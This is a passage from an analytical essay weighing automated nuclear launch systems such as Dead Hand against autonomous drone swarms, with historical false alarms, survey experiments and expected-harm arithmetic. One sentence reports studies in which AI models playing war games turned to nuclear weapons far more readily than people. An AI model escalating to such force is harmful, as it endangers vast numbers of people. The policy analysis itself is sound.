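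In the best-known false alarm, on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one American missile and then four more to Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty. According to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*, Petrov doubted the report mainly because he expected the United States to open a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites. He trusted ground radar more, and it showed nothing, but it could detect missiles only some minutes after launch, so the lack of a detection proved little at first.

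In *Delegating Destruction* (2026), the academic paper behind their August article, Schwartz and Horowitz write that Petrov decided not to report the warning. Petrov himself said he told his commander that the system was giving false information, although he was far from certain (*Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50*, Los Angeles Times, 2015).

### What the surviving record can prove

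These cases show that warning systems sometimes report attacks that are not happening. They are weaker evidence that only a person could have noticed the errors. The table checks each alarm against two simple rules that a programmer could have written.

| False alarm | Reported attack | Rule 1: wait until satellites and radar agree | Rule 2: ignore an attack too small to be a first strike |
|---|---|---|---|
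| November 1979 | Full-scale Soviet strike | No launch | Launch |
| June 1980 | 2 missiles, then 200 | No launch | Depends on the number shown |
| September 1983 | 5 American missiles | No launch, if the machine waits for radar | No launch |

The first rule would have handled all of them, so a careful program could arguably have done as well as the officers did. But waiting for radar uses up the minutes that automation is supposed to save, and programmers can only write rules for the faults they expect. Nobody had expected a test program to appear on the live display. Petrov's main reason also depended on something outside the warning system, namely what an American president would plausibly do.

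The record also says little about how reliable people are. If every alarm has the same independent chance *q* of ending in a launch, the chance that *n* alarms all end safely is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

For the five alarms above, counting all three in 1980, this gives a 59% chance that all end safely if *q* is one in ten. Even if *q* were 45%, all five would end safely about one time in 20, so five safe outcomes are too few to tell a safe system from a very dangerous one. There is also a selection effect. If one of these alarms had led to a full nuclear war, there would probably be nobody compiling the list, so any historian who can study nuclear false alarms is likely to find that people caught them all.

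The true number of alarms is also unknown. Historians learned of the one on 28 May 1980 only from a declassified memo, and its details are still secret. Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, wrote in 1979 that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and complained of complacency about them. If there had been 50 similar alarms and no launches, the same calculation would put *q* below about 6%, which is more reassuring but still high for a nuclear war.

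Specialists disagree about how dangerous these false alarms were. Huessy's *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report Debunking the Claim that False Warnings Nearly Led to War* uses a Senate inquiry to defend land-based missiles against the charge that they are on a hair trigger. Scott Sagan of Stanford University argues that the outcome could have been worse if an alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test or a political crisis. Brown became less confident after the 1980 alarms and told Carter, according to the National Security Archive, that he considered the situation "very serious".

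Journalists asked at the time whether Soviet officers might see American bombers preparing to fly and raise their own alert, which could set off a chain reaction. A Pentagon official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. If both sides had automated their responses, the chain reaction could have happened before anyone had time to question it.

### How Dead Hand was meant to work

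Dead Hand, the Soviet system that could pass launch authority to an official on duty, relied on different evidence. Schwartz and Horowitz write that, once someone had switched it on, it monitored radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors for a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. It checked its link to the leadership only if it detected an explosion. If the link was down, the system treated the leaders as dead, and the official took over in a protected bunker. According to the National Security Archive, a few people in the bunker could then fire command rockets, which would transmit launch orders to the missiles in their silos.

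None of the false alarms of 1979 to 1983 would have met these conditions, because no bomb had gone off. Dead Hand needed two things to go wrong together, an apparent explosion and a lost link. If each had a one in 1,000 chance of happening on a given day, and they were independent, both would happen on the same day about once in a million days. They would not be fully independent, though, because an accident at a weapons depot could shake the ground, release radiation and cut the telephone lines.

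The bunker crew was a weaker safeguard than Petrov. He could speak to a commander and wait for the radar, but the crew would take over only when they could reach nobody above them. They would have little information beyond the sensor readings, and the system would already have classified the leadership as dead. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, was uneasy that the system left launch orders to a few people "with so much automation".

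The Soviet Union built Dead Hand because it feared that an American strike on its leaders and control centres would leave its missiles without orders. Drone makers face the same problem on a much smaller scale when a jammer cuts the control link. Both solve it by giving the system at the other end enough instructions to operate without the link.

An autonomous drone that loses contact continues an attack that somebody has already ordered, so an enemy gains little by jamming it. Dead Hand, by contrast, used lost contact as evidence in deciding who could start a launch. An enemy who cut the Soviet leaders' communications, perhaps hoping to prevent retaliation, would have met one of the two conditions for it.

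Schwartz and Horowitz say Dead Hand may still be active in some form. The National Security Archive wrote in 2012 that only Russian declassification could show how the system had evolved.

### The case for an American version

In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *War on the Rocks* that the United States needs its own Dead Hand. As Schwartz and Horowitz summarise the case, hypersonic weapons, stealthy cruise missiles and nuclear-armed underwater drones leave a country much less time to respond. An enemy might hope to destroy the command system before the president could order retaliation, or the president might make a bad decision in a hurry. Automatic retaliation would make it pointless for an enemy to attack the command system first.

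Short warning was already a problem by the early 1970s. Satellites gave 25 to 30 minutes' notice of a Soviet missile launch, but the radar that watched for launches from submarines off the American coast might give only three to seven. The United States responded by keeping a command post ready to fly. In *Out of the Loop*, an earlier version of their paper, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) add that presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan also delegated authority to launch in various circumstances. Delegation creates the risk of a launch by a rogue or mistaken officer, but it leaves the decision to a person who can doubt the warning.

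Chris McGuire, a former State Department specialist on nuclear arms control, thinks an American Dead Hand would add a lot of risk for very little benefit. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 podcast discussion, McGuire said that the United States has planned extensively for the loss of its leaders and is confident that its forces would obey an order. In this view, Russia trusts its people less and so may have more reason to automate.

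Submarines provide another answer to Lowther and McGiffin. If an enemy cannot find them, a president or a successor can wait to be sure of what has happened and order retaliation hours later. Schwartz and Horowitz therefore recommend strengthening forces that can survive a first strike, to reduce the temptation to automate. But McGuire worries that AI will soon pick out a submarine's faint signals from ocean noise. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms-control official who took part in the same discussion, doesn't think this is close. If McGuire is right, the case for a Dead Hand, which he rejects, becomes stronger.

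Automation also brings dangers that are smaller with a human chain of command. Schwartz and Horowitz warn that hackers could trigger a launch or disable retaliation, and that a machine may act too fast for anyone to correct it. A War on the Rocks article on the bargaining argument concludes that the risks of leaving nuclear war partly to chance, with AI involved, outweigh any likely gain.

### AI that warns and AI that launches

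Many specialists who reject automated launch still want AI in early warning. McGuire said that people who summarise the American position as "no AI" in nuclear command and control are "profoundly wrong", because AI will be very useful for detecting attacks. Vaddi added that faster analysis could give a president more time, and that even a few extra minutes matter. Schwartz and Horowitz note that the gain would be smaller against a country with few missiles, since there is less data to process.

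A rough calculation shows why the distinction makes sense. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any day is one in 100,000, or about one attack in 270 years. The warning system detects every real attack and gives a false alarm one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. False alarms are then ten times as common as real ones, so when the alarm sounds, the chance that missiles are coming is only about 9%. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, that chance would rise to 50%. This would be a large improvement for an officer who checks the warning, but 50% is still far too low to let a machine launch on the alarm alone.

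AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that AI is not fit to make the launch decision because an opponent could manipulate the data it receives and there are no records of nuclear wars to train it on. McGuire also cites studies in which AI models playing war games turned to nuclear weapons much more readily than people do, though better models may behave differently. Vaddi objects that using a nuclear weapon is a political decision, in which a president has to judge how people in both countries would react. This objection would apply even to a very capable machine.

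The first two reasons also apply, less strongly, to early warning. A model built to detect attacks has almost no real ones to train on, and an enemy could try to deceive it. In 1979, staff could check NORAD's display against data from the satellites and radars that were supposed to be feeding it. If an AI system combined all the sensor data into one estimate, officers might lose that check unless they could still see each sensor's data separately. Even if AI formally has no part in the launch decision, its output can determine that decision if the people making it have no other information.

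### Promises to keep a human in control

Several governments have promised to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons. The promises differ in strength and in how much of the process they cover.

| Date | Who made it | What it covers | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, in its Nuclear Posture Review | A human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision to start or end nuclear use | A later administration can change it |
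| 2022 | Britain and France | Their own versions of the American commitment | National policy, not a treaty |
| 2024 | United States and China | Humans, not AI, control the decision to use nuclear weapons | The same sentence in two accounts of a meeting |
| Defence act for 2025 | US Congress | Human control over nuclear decisions, including positive human action to carry them out | Applies only to the United States |

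McGuire suggested the American commitment of 2022 at the White House in 2021 and recalls that Pentagon officials found the idea odd, since nobody would want to automate the launch decision anyway. The Chinese statement took about two more years of diplomacy. Vaddi counts it as a success but would not call it an agreement. The statement is narrower than the American text because it covers only the decision itself.

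All of these still stood, at least officially, when ChinaTalk recorded its discussion in 2026. During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, a spokesperson said that a human must remain in the loop for any decision to use nuclear weapons and that no change was under consideration. In August, Schwartz and Horowitz still described the understanding between Washington and Beijing as informal. They want a legally binding agreement that includes more nuclear powers, and they want each country to write it into its own law, though they concede that checking compliance might be impossible.

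Russia has made no comparable pledge. Even if it did, a pledge to keep a human in the loop might not rule out Dead Hand, which leaves the last step to the official in the bunker. A useful agreement would have to require that a person be present and specify what that person must know and whom they must be able to reach.

### Would an automated threat work?

Dead Hand was meant to guarantee retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz were more worried that a government could use automation to get its way in a crisis. Threats against a nuclear-armed country are usually hard to make convincing, because carrying them out would invite a devastating reply. The economist Thomas Schelling compared such crises to two drivers heading straight at each other, where the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other driver has to. A leader who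 hands the launch decision to a computer might achieve the same effect, since fear of the reply would not stop the computer from launching.

To test this, Schwartz and Horowitz described a crisis set in 2030. Russia, still led by Vladimir Putin, has invaded Estonia, a NATO member that Britain is bound to defend. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against the invaders. In the human-controlled version, the launch would follow an ordinary order. In the automated version, Russia's AI systems would launch by themselves if its early-warning systems detected the NATO attack. Both versions say that British and American intelligence has confirmed the threat is in effect.

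This imaginary Russian system is more dangerous than Dead Hand in one respect, because it reacts to a warning of conventional missiles or aircraft, while Dead Hand waited for a nuclear explosion. Warning systems gave false alarms in 1979, 1980 and 1983.

The researchers ran the experiment three times. In September 2023, they surveyed 800 members of the British public, about half of whom read each version. In February 2024, they surveyed about 1,060 and removed a sentence saying that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision, because that wording might have exaggerated the effect. In October 2024, 117 members of parliament read both versions in random order. Labour MPs made up 67% of this group, compared with 61% of the House of Commons.

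In the first survey, people who read the automated version put the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon 12.3 percentage points higher on average. The August article gives "over 13" points and mentions more than 1,000 citizens, so its figure probably comes from the second survey. In the first survey, 20% were strongly opposed to crossing Putin's red line when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9% when it was not. The effect on willingness to back down was in the same direction in the second survey but was not statistically significant.

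Members of parliament responded differently. The table shows their average answers, including their responses to a vaguer threat that did not mention nuclear use. Higher numbers on the 7-point scale mean more reluctance to cross the red line.

| Question to MPs | Vague threat | Nuclear threat, human-controlled | Nuclear threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
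| Reluctance to cross the line | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| Chance that Russia uses one by accident | Not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

Automation made almost no difference to whether MPs believed the threat, but it made them about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the line, which in a group of 117 is ten or eleven people. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. MPs might also find it easier to explain to voters why they had backed down from a machine.

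The size of the effect depends on the measure. The share of MPs who supported crossing the line was 13.3 percentage points lower under the automated threat than under the vague one, and automation accounts for about nine of those points, or two-thirds. On the full 7-point scale, the total change was 0.56, and automation accounts for only 0.18 of it, about a third. Most of the rest came from making an explicit nuclear threat at all. The average MP leaned toward defying Putin in every version, since all three scores are below the middle of the scale.

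The scenario removed the hardest part of making such a threat, which is convincing the other side that the machine exists and is switched on. A real government would have reason to bluff, because a bluff that is believed brings the benefit without the danger, and it is unlikely to hand over source code to prove its claim. Schwartz and Horowitz reply that a threat may work even if the other side thinks it only might be true, but their experiment did not vary how believable the threat was. It also covered only one country and one crisis, and MPs reading a page of text face none of the pressure of a cabinet that might lose a city.

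Another experiment suggests caution about how much AI itself changes decisions. In 2023 crisis simulations described in CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability*, players with at least ten years of national security experience faced a rival great power. How much AI the rival used had no observable effect on the players' strategy. This does not directly contradict the survey experiment, since the simulations varied AI across the rival's whole security apparatus rather than in the control of its nuclear launch.

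### Players who chose to automate

The British respondents faced a threat, while a crisis game shows why the side with the weapons might automate them. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on 580 players in 115 teams. The lead researcher, Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution at Stanford, is not the Schneider who interviewed Horowitz. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbour, first over an uprising in a border region and then during an invasion.

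The researchers randomly gave some teams a cyber weapon that could stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear missiles. They told some teams that the neighbour had the same weapon against them. Other teams had both conditions or neither. No team used nuclear weapons in the first stage. In the second, 9% did, and all of these teams had the cyber weapon. Among teams that had the weapon and were not told that the neighbour had it, 21% used nuclear weapons.

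Teams that feared losing control of their missiles did not rush to fire them first, and many became more cautious. Some, however, looked for ways to launch without the threatened command link. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another delegated retaliation to lower-level commanders and intended to tell the enemy so. Those commanders were to respond to a nuclear attack or to a successful attack on the command system, so a computer intrusion could have started a nuclear war.

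Schneider and colleagues do not say how many teams chose automation, so the game shows that players will choose it but not how often. They deliberately made the cyber weapon much more effective than a real one is likely to be, and the players had no live opponent to respond to their plans. Only about 16% of the players described themselves as having nuclear expertise. Still, the players had a wide choice of responses and came up with automation without being prompted.

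### When losing control is the purpose

The players who mentioned dead hands wanted their forces to keep working if the enemy cut the link, and they wanted the enemy to know that cutting it would not help. Drone makers normally have only the first motive. A crew that gives an FPV drone terminal guidance wants it to hit a truck despite the jammer, and would keep the ability to call it off if the radio allowed. Losing that ability is a drawback, which engineers can reduce with time limits and stop commands.

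The power of an automated nuclear threat to make others back down comes from the government's inability to call off the launch. Any safeguard that lets a leader cancel the launch gives the other side a reason to expect that the leader will. In the first British survey, people who read the automated version put the chance of an accidental launch more than 13 points higher, and Schwartz and Horowitz point out that this fear could make a target give way. A government engaged in nuclear blackmail might therefore prefer not to correct the impression that accidents are likely, whereas an army has reason to fix drones with a reputation for going wrong.

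This difference in incentives supports the August article's claim about risk, because armies have more reason to make drones safe than a blackmailer would have to make an automated launch system safe. MPs saw no significant increase in accident risk from automation, so the leaders who would decide on such a system may also fear it less than the public does.

Schwartz and Horowitz also describe how the two kinds of automation could be linked. If AI makes conventional war much faster, a country that fears sudden defeat may become more willing to automate its nuclear command before an enemy can destroy it. Drones could add to that fear even if they never carried or went near a nuclear weapon.

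A government could also use drones to make the kind of threat Schelling described. It might announce that a swarm will attack any ship that crosses a certain line and that nobody will be able to stop it. The drones' inability to receive a stop command, otherwise an unwanted side effect of jamming, would then be part of the threat, and the government would have little reason to fix it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation might make conventional threats more believable too, but they have not tested this.

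## Calculating the difference in harm

Schwartz and Horowitz argue that a swarm nobody can call off threatens less damage than a nuclear missile nobody can call off, because each drone carries so little explosive. This is clearly true of one drone compared with one missile, although the size of the gap varies more than two-hundredfold depending on the measure. The comparison is harder when an army launches a million drones a year and a government never launches its missiles.

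### One weapon at a time

An FPV drone usually carries about a kilogram of explosive, according to Choussat (2026). Schneier's *The Future of Drone Warfare* quotes a Ukrainian instructor who puts the maximum at 2.5 kg, so 1.5 kg is a fair middle value. A basic Shahed-type drone carries about 50 kg. The Hiroshima bomb released about as much energy as 15 million kilograms (15 kilotons) of TNT. Most warheads on American submarines yield either 90 or 455 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

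Dividing 15 million kilograms by 1.5 gives ten million FPV drones for one Hiroshima bomb. But a large bomb wastes much of its energy on ground it has already flattened. The shock wave spreads through a volume, so the distance at which it still has a given pressure grows with the cube root of the energy. The area inside that distance grows with the square of the distance:

blast area ∝ energy^(2/3)

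An explosion with eight times the energy produces the same blast pressure out to twice the radius, and so over four times the area. The Hiroshima bomb released about ten million times the energy of an FPV drone's warhead, so it covered only about 46,000 times the area. In principle, 46,000 FPV drones could put as much ground under the same blast pressure as the bomb did.

| Weapon | Energy in TNT | FPV drones with the same energy | FPV drones with the same blast area |
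|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone | 1.5 kg | 1 | 1 |
| Shahed-type drone | 50 kg | 33 | 10 |
| Hiroshima bomb | 15 kilotons | 10 million | 46,000 |
| Smaller submarine warhead | 90 kilotons | 60 million | 153,000 |
| Larger submarine warhead | 455 kilotons | 303 million | 451,000 |

Azhnyuk put Ukraine's output at about four million FPV drones a year. A year's output has 40% of the energy of a Hiroshima bomb, but the combined blast area of 86 such bombs.

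Neither measure counts deaths. *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020) puts the number killed at Hiroshima at about 20,000 soldiers and between 70,000 and 126,000 civilians. For 46,000 FPV drones to kill as many people, each would have to kill two or three. Crews whose missions fail 85 to 90% of the time would average far fewer. The 29 jet-powered drones that attacked Kyiv on 2 December 2026 carried much heavier warheads and killed nine people. At that rate, it would take between 290,000 and 470,000 such drones to match Hiroshima. The rate comes from one night in a city with air defences, shelters and some warning, and drones sent against an unprepared crowd would kill more.

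Both measures also leave out heat and radiation. A nuclear explosion can burn people and set fire to materials kilometres away, according to the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), and its blast starts more fires among the rubble. In clear air, heat weakens with roughly the square of distance, so the area it can set on fire grows almost in proportion to the explosion's energy, faster than the blast area does. A modern warhead is therefore equivalent to more drones than the last column of the table shows. Radioactive fallout widens the gap further, since it can kill people far downwind and days later.

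Interception raises the number of drones needed to match Hiroshima's damage, while aiming lowers it. Choussat reports that 75% of some types of drone never reach their targets. If defenders stopped three-quarters of the FPV drones, an attacker would need to launch about 186,000 to cover Hiroshima's blast area, instead of 46,000. But the blast measure treats drones as if they exploded in an even grid, whether or not anyone was there, so it understates the damage from a drone that steers to a fuel depot or a group of soldiers.

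### From one warhead to a nuclear war

A mistaken launch might not be limited to one warhead. At the start of 2026, nine countries had about 12,187 nuclear weapons, including 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high alert, according to *World nuclear forces* (2026), the yearly count by the Stockholm research institute SIPRI. If each of the weapons on high alert had a yield of 90 to 455 kilotons, their combined yield would be between 190 and 1,000 megatons.

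*Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War Volume II* reports that several studies in the 1980s estimated that blast, heat and fallout in a large war would kill several hundred million people. Those studies assumed at least 5,000 megatons, five times the top of the range for today's high-alert warheads, so their totals are probably too high for a war fought with only those warheads. The National Academies' committee suggested more modern cases for future modelling: 2,000 warheads between major powers, 400 in a moderate exchange, 150 between regional powers, and a single detonation. It also thought a country was more likely to use about half of its arsenal than all of it.

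Famine could kill far more people than the explosions in a nuclear war. Smoke from burning cities might rise into the upper atmosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, and dim the sun for years. The review *Extinction of the human species* cites estimates by Xia and colleagues that more than two billion people could die after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between Russia and the United States. It also cites Reisner and colleagues, who expect much less soot and milder effects.

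This dispute is mainly about how much soot gets that high. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, explains that scientists largely agree the cooling would be severe if a lot of soot does. University researchers tend to think it would, while scientists at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons tend to doubt it. Ross suspects the laboratories of having an interest in the answer, since severe cooling would make a first strike suicidal. That may be so, but their fire models could still be right, and the National Academies' committee declined to pick a side. It found that the uncertainty grows at every step from explosion to fire, smoke, climate, harvest and society. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

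The famine figures also depend on politics. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter and the food system* predicts that harvests would fail and trade would break down in a cascade, in countries far from the fighting. Governments could presumably save many people by continuing to trade and changing their crops. So a mistaken launch could kill about 100,000 people if it involved one small warhead, 100 million if it led to a large exchange, or several billion if the pessimistic climate models are right.

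### Expected harm, with numbers

Multiplying the number of failures expected in a year by the deaths from each gives expected harm in deaths per year. Suppose armed forces make a million autonomous strikes a year, 1% of them hit the wrong target, and each wrong strike kills one person:

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 1 = 10,000 deaths a year

Now suppose some country has an automated launch system, with a one in 10,000 chance each year of a mistaken launch that kills 100 million people:

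0.0001 × 100,000,000 = 10,000 deaths a year

The two results are equal, even though a nuclear warhead is far more destructive than a drone. The inputs are illustrations, not estimates. Nobody has published a rate of wrong strikes for autonomous drones, and the success rates from Ukraine include hits and misses but not deaths of people other than the target.

The next table gives the yearly chance of a mistaken launch at which expected deaths from automated launch would equal those from drones. If the real chance is higher, automated launch would kill more people on average.

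| Deaths from a mistaken launch | Break-even chance if drones wrongly kill 10,000 a year | Break-even chance if drones wrongly kill 1,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (one bomb like Hiroshima's) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 2 billion (the India–Pakistan famine estimate) | 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 2 million |
| 5 billion (the Russia–United States famine estimate) | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 5 million |

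A one in 10,000 chance of a mistaken launch each year would be very good for a machine that launches on warning. Warning systems gave about one serious false alarm a year between 1979 and 1983. If that rate still held, the machine would have to reject all but one in 10,000 false alarms. *Preliminary Automated Determination of Edibility of Alternative Foods*, a paper on what people might eat if smoke blocked the sun, cites two models that put the chance of full-scale nuclear war from all causes at about 1% a year. If automation raised that risk by a hundredth of its present size, it would add one in 10,000 a year. If it raised the risk by a tenth, the expected toll would be 100,000 deaths a year.

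A government could reduce the danger by switching the system on only during a crisis, though that is also when a false alarm would be most believable. A system like Dead Hand, which waited for signs of an actual explosion, might be much safer than one that launched on warning.

The estimate of harm from drones could also be too low. Four million strikes a year with a 5% error rate would kill 200,000 people by mistake. A mistaken nuclear launch that killed 100 million would need a yearly chance of one in 500 to cause as many deaths on average. That many wrong strikes would be an extraordinary scandal for any army that cared about its reputation, but other armies might tolerate them.

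For most plausible inputs, the expected harm from automated nuclear launch is larger than from autonomous drone swarms, and often much larger. Schwartz and Horowitz's conclusion still holds, but it depends on more than destructive power. Either the chance of a mistaken launch must be well above the break-even value, or armies must keep the drone error rate low.

### Why equal averages can hide different risks

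In the first pair of examples, both risks average 10,000 deaths a year. If the drones' mistakes are independent of one another, the drones will mistakenly kill between about 9,800 and 10,200 people in 95 years out of 100. The automated launch system has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing 100 million people, and otherwise kills nobody. Over a century, the drones would almost certainly kill about a million people by mistake, while the launch system would have about a 1% chance of killing 100 million and a 99% chance of killing nobody.

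A nuclear war would do damage that a count of deaths leaves out. Survivors of a mistaken drone strike still have hospitals, courts and harvests. *Extinction of the human species* considers it unlikely that a nuclear war would directly end humanity, but a society that lost its cities and then its food might not recover for generations, if ever. This is a reason to weigh the two risks differently, but not to ignore routine harm. Each death from a drone matters as much as a death in a nuclear war, and it would be perverse to accept 10,000 certain deaths a year because they come one at a time and no longer make the news.

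Armies can also learn from frequent small failures. Suppose investigators find the causes of wrong strikes and engineers halve the error rate every year. Yearly deaths then run 10,000, 5,000, 2,500 and so on, and the total never exceeds 20,000 however long the army keeps using the drones. The owners of an automated launch system could study false alarms that it correctly rejected, but its first wrongful launch might start a nuclear war that leaves them no chance to correct it.

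This advantage depends on the army finding out what its drones hit, which is hard when they attack in radio silence. To claim that it can learn, an army would have to send people or other drones to check.

### The strikes that autonomy replaces

Piloted drones and artillery also cause harm, so the effect of autonomy is the difference between the harm done by autonomous strikes and the harm done by the strikes they replace. If a million autonomous strikes cause 10,000 wrongful deaths, and piloted drones would have caused 5,000 in the same number of attacks, autonomy has added 5,000 deaths. If the strikes instead replaced artillery that would have caused 30,000, autonomy has prevented 20,000.

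The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks robots could reduce harm. As Kallenborn summarises his argument, robots can hold their fire because they are expendable, anger and fear don't cloud their judgment, and they may see better and combine more information than a soldier can. Kallenborn doubts several of these reasons, because calm helps only if a machine's judgment is close to a person's, and an army that has paid for a robot won't want to lose it.

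Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, points out in the World Economic Forum article *Robots in war* (2016) that the argument assumes the same attacks in the same places, with a machine in place of the soldier. That is like assuming armies would use cruise missiles only where they once used spears. Attacks are likely to become more frequent if they are cheaper and less dangerous for the attacker. Suppose an army goes from 500,000 piloted strikes a year with a 2% error rate to 1.5 million autonomous strikes with a 1% error rate. If each error kills one person, wrongful deaths rise from 10,000 to 15,000 a year, although the error rate has halved.

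Autonomy reduces wrongful deaths only if the error rate falls by a larger factor than the number of strikes rises. Russell (2022) adds that different people may use the weapons and choose different targets in less clear-cut settings, so the old error rate may not apply. The objection that strikes will rise is strong in Ukraine, where both armies have increased their drone attacks enormously, but weaker where the number of targets limits the number of strikes. If guided drones need 1.3 launches for each hit instead of 6.7, as the CSIS figures imply, an army with a fixed list of targets will launch fewer drones.

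The same test applies to nuclear weapons. People can also launch them by mistake, so the relevant figure is the risk that automation adds. Defenders of automation would subtract the expected harm of any wars that guaranteed retaliation deterred, but nobody can measure that.

### One fault in many drones

The narrow range of 9,800 to 10,200 deaths assumed that each drone fails independently, but drones that run the same software share its flaws. If a program mistakes a kind of school bus for an army truck, every drone with that program will make the mistake wherever it encounters such a bus. This kind of common-mode failure, which can also make a jammed swarm lose its links all at once, widens the spread of outcomes without changing the average.

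Suppose an army launches 1,000 drones, each with a 1% chance of attacking the wrong target. If the chances are independent, about ten drones go wrong, and more than 25 almost never do. If one shared fault decides the matter, there is a 99% chance that no drone goes wrong and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. The average is ten in both cases. For cases in between, statisticians use a correlation, ρ, that runs from 0 (independent) to 1 (all fail together). For *n* drones that each fail with probability *p*, the standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is

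√( *n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ) )

This gives about 3 if the drones are independent and about 32 if the correlation is only 0.1, so a raid in which 60 or 70 drones attack the wrong thing would not be surprising in the second case. Small tests would tend to miss the problem, because a trial with 20 drones on one range usually won't include the bus.

Software updates make this worse, because an army can install a new fault on its whole fleet overnight. An enemy who broke into the update system could install one on purpose. Russell warns that the balance between two robot-armed countries could shift in a night for either reason, and that many military analysts worry about an accidental war, a military version of the 2010 flash crash. Kallenborn worries that the software may be so complex that nobody spots a coding error until it sends a swarm against friendly soldiers or civilians,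 or over a border. The 737 MAX crashes fit this pattern, since the rest of the fleet kept flying with the same software for months after the first crash.

The damage is still limited, because an army can stop launching once the first drones go wrong. In the earlier example of a raid on a city 500 km away, 227 Shahed-type drones would be in the air by then. If a shared fault sent them all into housing, and they killed people at the rate of the December attack on Kyiv, about 70 people would die. That would be a massacre, but a mistaken launch of one nuclear warhead could kill over a thousand times as many.

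An army could further reduce the maximum harm by launching in waves and checking the results of each, or by giving different parts of the fleet separately written software, so that one bug grounds or misdirects only some of the drones. Separate software helps less if the teams writing it trained their programs on the same photographs of Russian tanks, because the programs may then make the same mistakes.

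### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

The ceiling is low because it applies to accidents in an ordinary raid, but somebody might deliberately launch far more drones. In 2017 Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, released *Slaughterbots*, a film in which tiny drones hunt and kill thousands of people. Russell told the NZ Herald that autonomous weapons are "much more dangerous than nuclear weapons", the opposite of what Schwartz and Horowitz claim.

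Russell's main argument is that autonomous weapons would need far fewer people than rifles do. A million Kalashnikovs need a million soldiers to fire them and a country to feed and supply those soldiers, while a million autonomous weapons would need only a few people to buy and program them. Russell imagines that a regular shipping container might one day hold a million very small ones. Because nobody has to supervise each weapon, a user could release all of them at once, so the damage grows with the number of weapons instead of the number of soldiers.

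CSIS counted three to six people for each hit by a piloted FPV drone, so 46,000 simultaneous attacks would need between 140,000 and 280,000 people. Software that flew the drones and chose their targets would eliminate the need for nearly all of them. Autonomy therefore greatly increases the destruction a single human decision can cause, even though each warhead is no more powerful. A single decision to launch nuclear weapons could already cause enormous destruction without automation. Schwartz and Horowitz miss this difference because they compare the weapons one by one.

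Russell also thinks drones are dangerous because a campaign could escalate gradually. Using even one nuclear weapon would cross a line that everyone recognises, but a drone campaign could grow from ten deaths to a thousand and then to 100,000 without crossing such a line. It would also leave the buildings standing for the attacker to use.

Kallenborn, who wrote the 2020 study for a US Air Force research centre, reaches a similar conclusion more carefully. He distinguishes weapons of mass destruction from other weapons by how many people they can kill, whether they can spare civilians, and how they kill. He finds that armed swarms that move and choose their targets without human control meet the first two criteria. An army can always add more drones, and in his view software could not reliably tell fighters from non-fighters. The swarms do not meet the third, because drones kill with ordinary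 explosives rather than disease, poison or radiation. In a talk announced by START's *Swarms of Mass Destruction*, he compared these swarms with chemical weapons and "potentially" with low-yield nuclear weapons.

The result of the test about civilians depends on the software of 2020, and Kallenborn accepts that better recognition could change it. The test about numbers is too easy to pass on its own, since enough artillery shells would also meet any threshold, and nobody calls a shell a weapon of mass destruction. Russell's point about manpower answers this objection, because firing that many shells takes many gun crews.

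Kallenborn's examples are also weaker evidence than they might seem. In an article for the Modern War Institute, he notes that Intel went from flying 100 drones at once in 2016 to 2,018 in 2018, and that 2,018 drones with bombs could certainly cause mass casualties. But Intel's were light-show drones, which follow planned routes through empty air and don't have to find targets or survive being shot at.

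### Cost, logistics and defences

Paul Scharre replied to the film within weeks. In a summary that CNAS (2017) published, he called it "very much science fiction". Mind Matters (2018) quotes the four assumptions he objected to: that governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction, that they will have no effective defence against these drones, that they will be unable to keep them from terrorists, and that terrorists will be capable of large coordinated attacks. Scharre thought these assumptions ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

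The war in Ukraine has weakened some of these objections. Several governments now mass-produce small attack drones, although for use against armies, and jamming has become a less dependable defence as drones need fewer signals. Choussat argues that the remaining obstacles are smaller than they look, because killing civilians indiscriminately takes much less capable software than a battlefield drone needs to tell friend from enemy and get past camouflage and decoys. He expects the main buyers to be weak or hostile states that want a way to threaten a stronger country.

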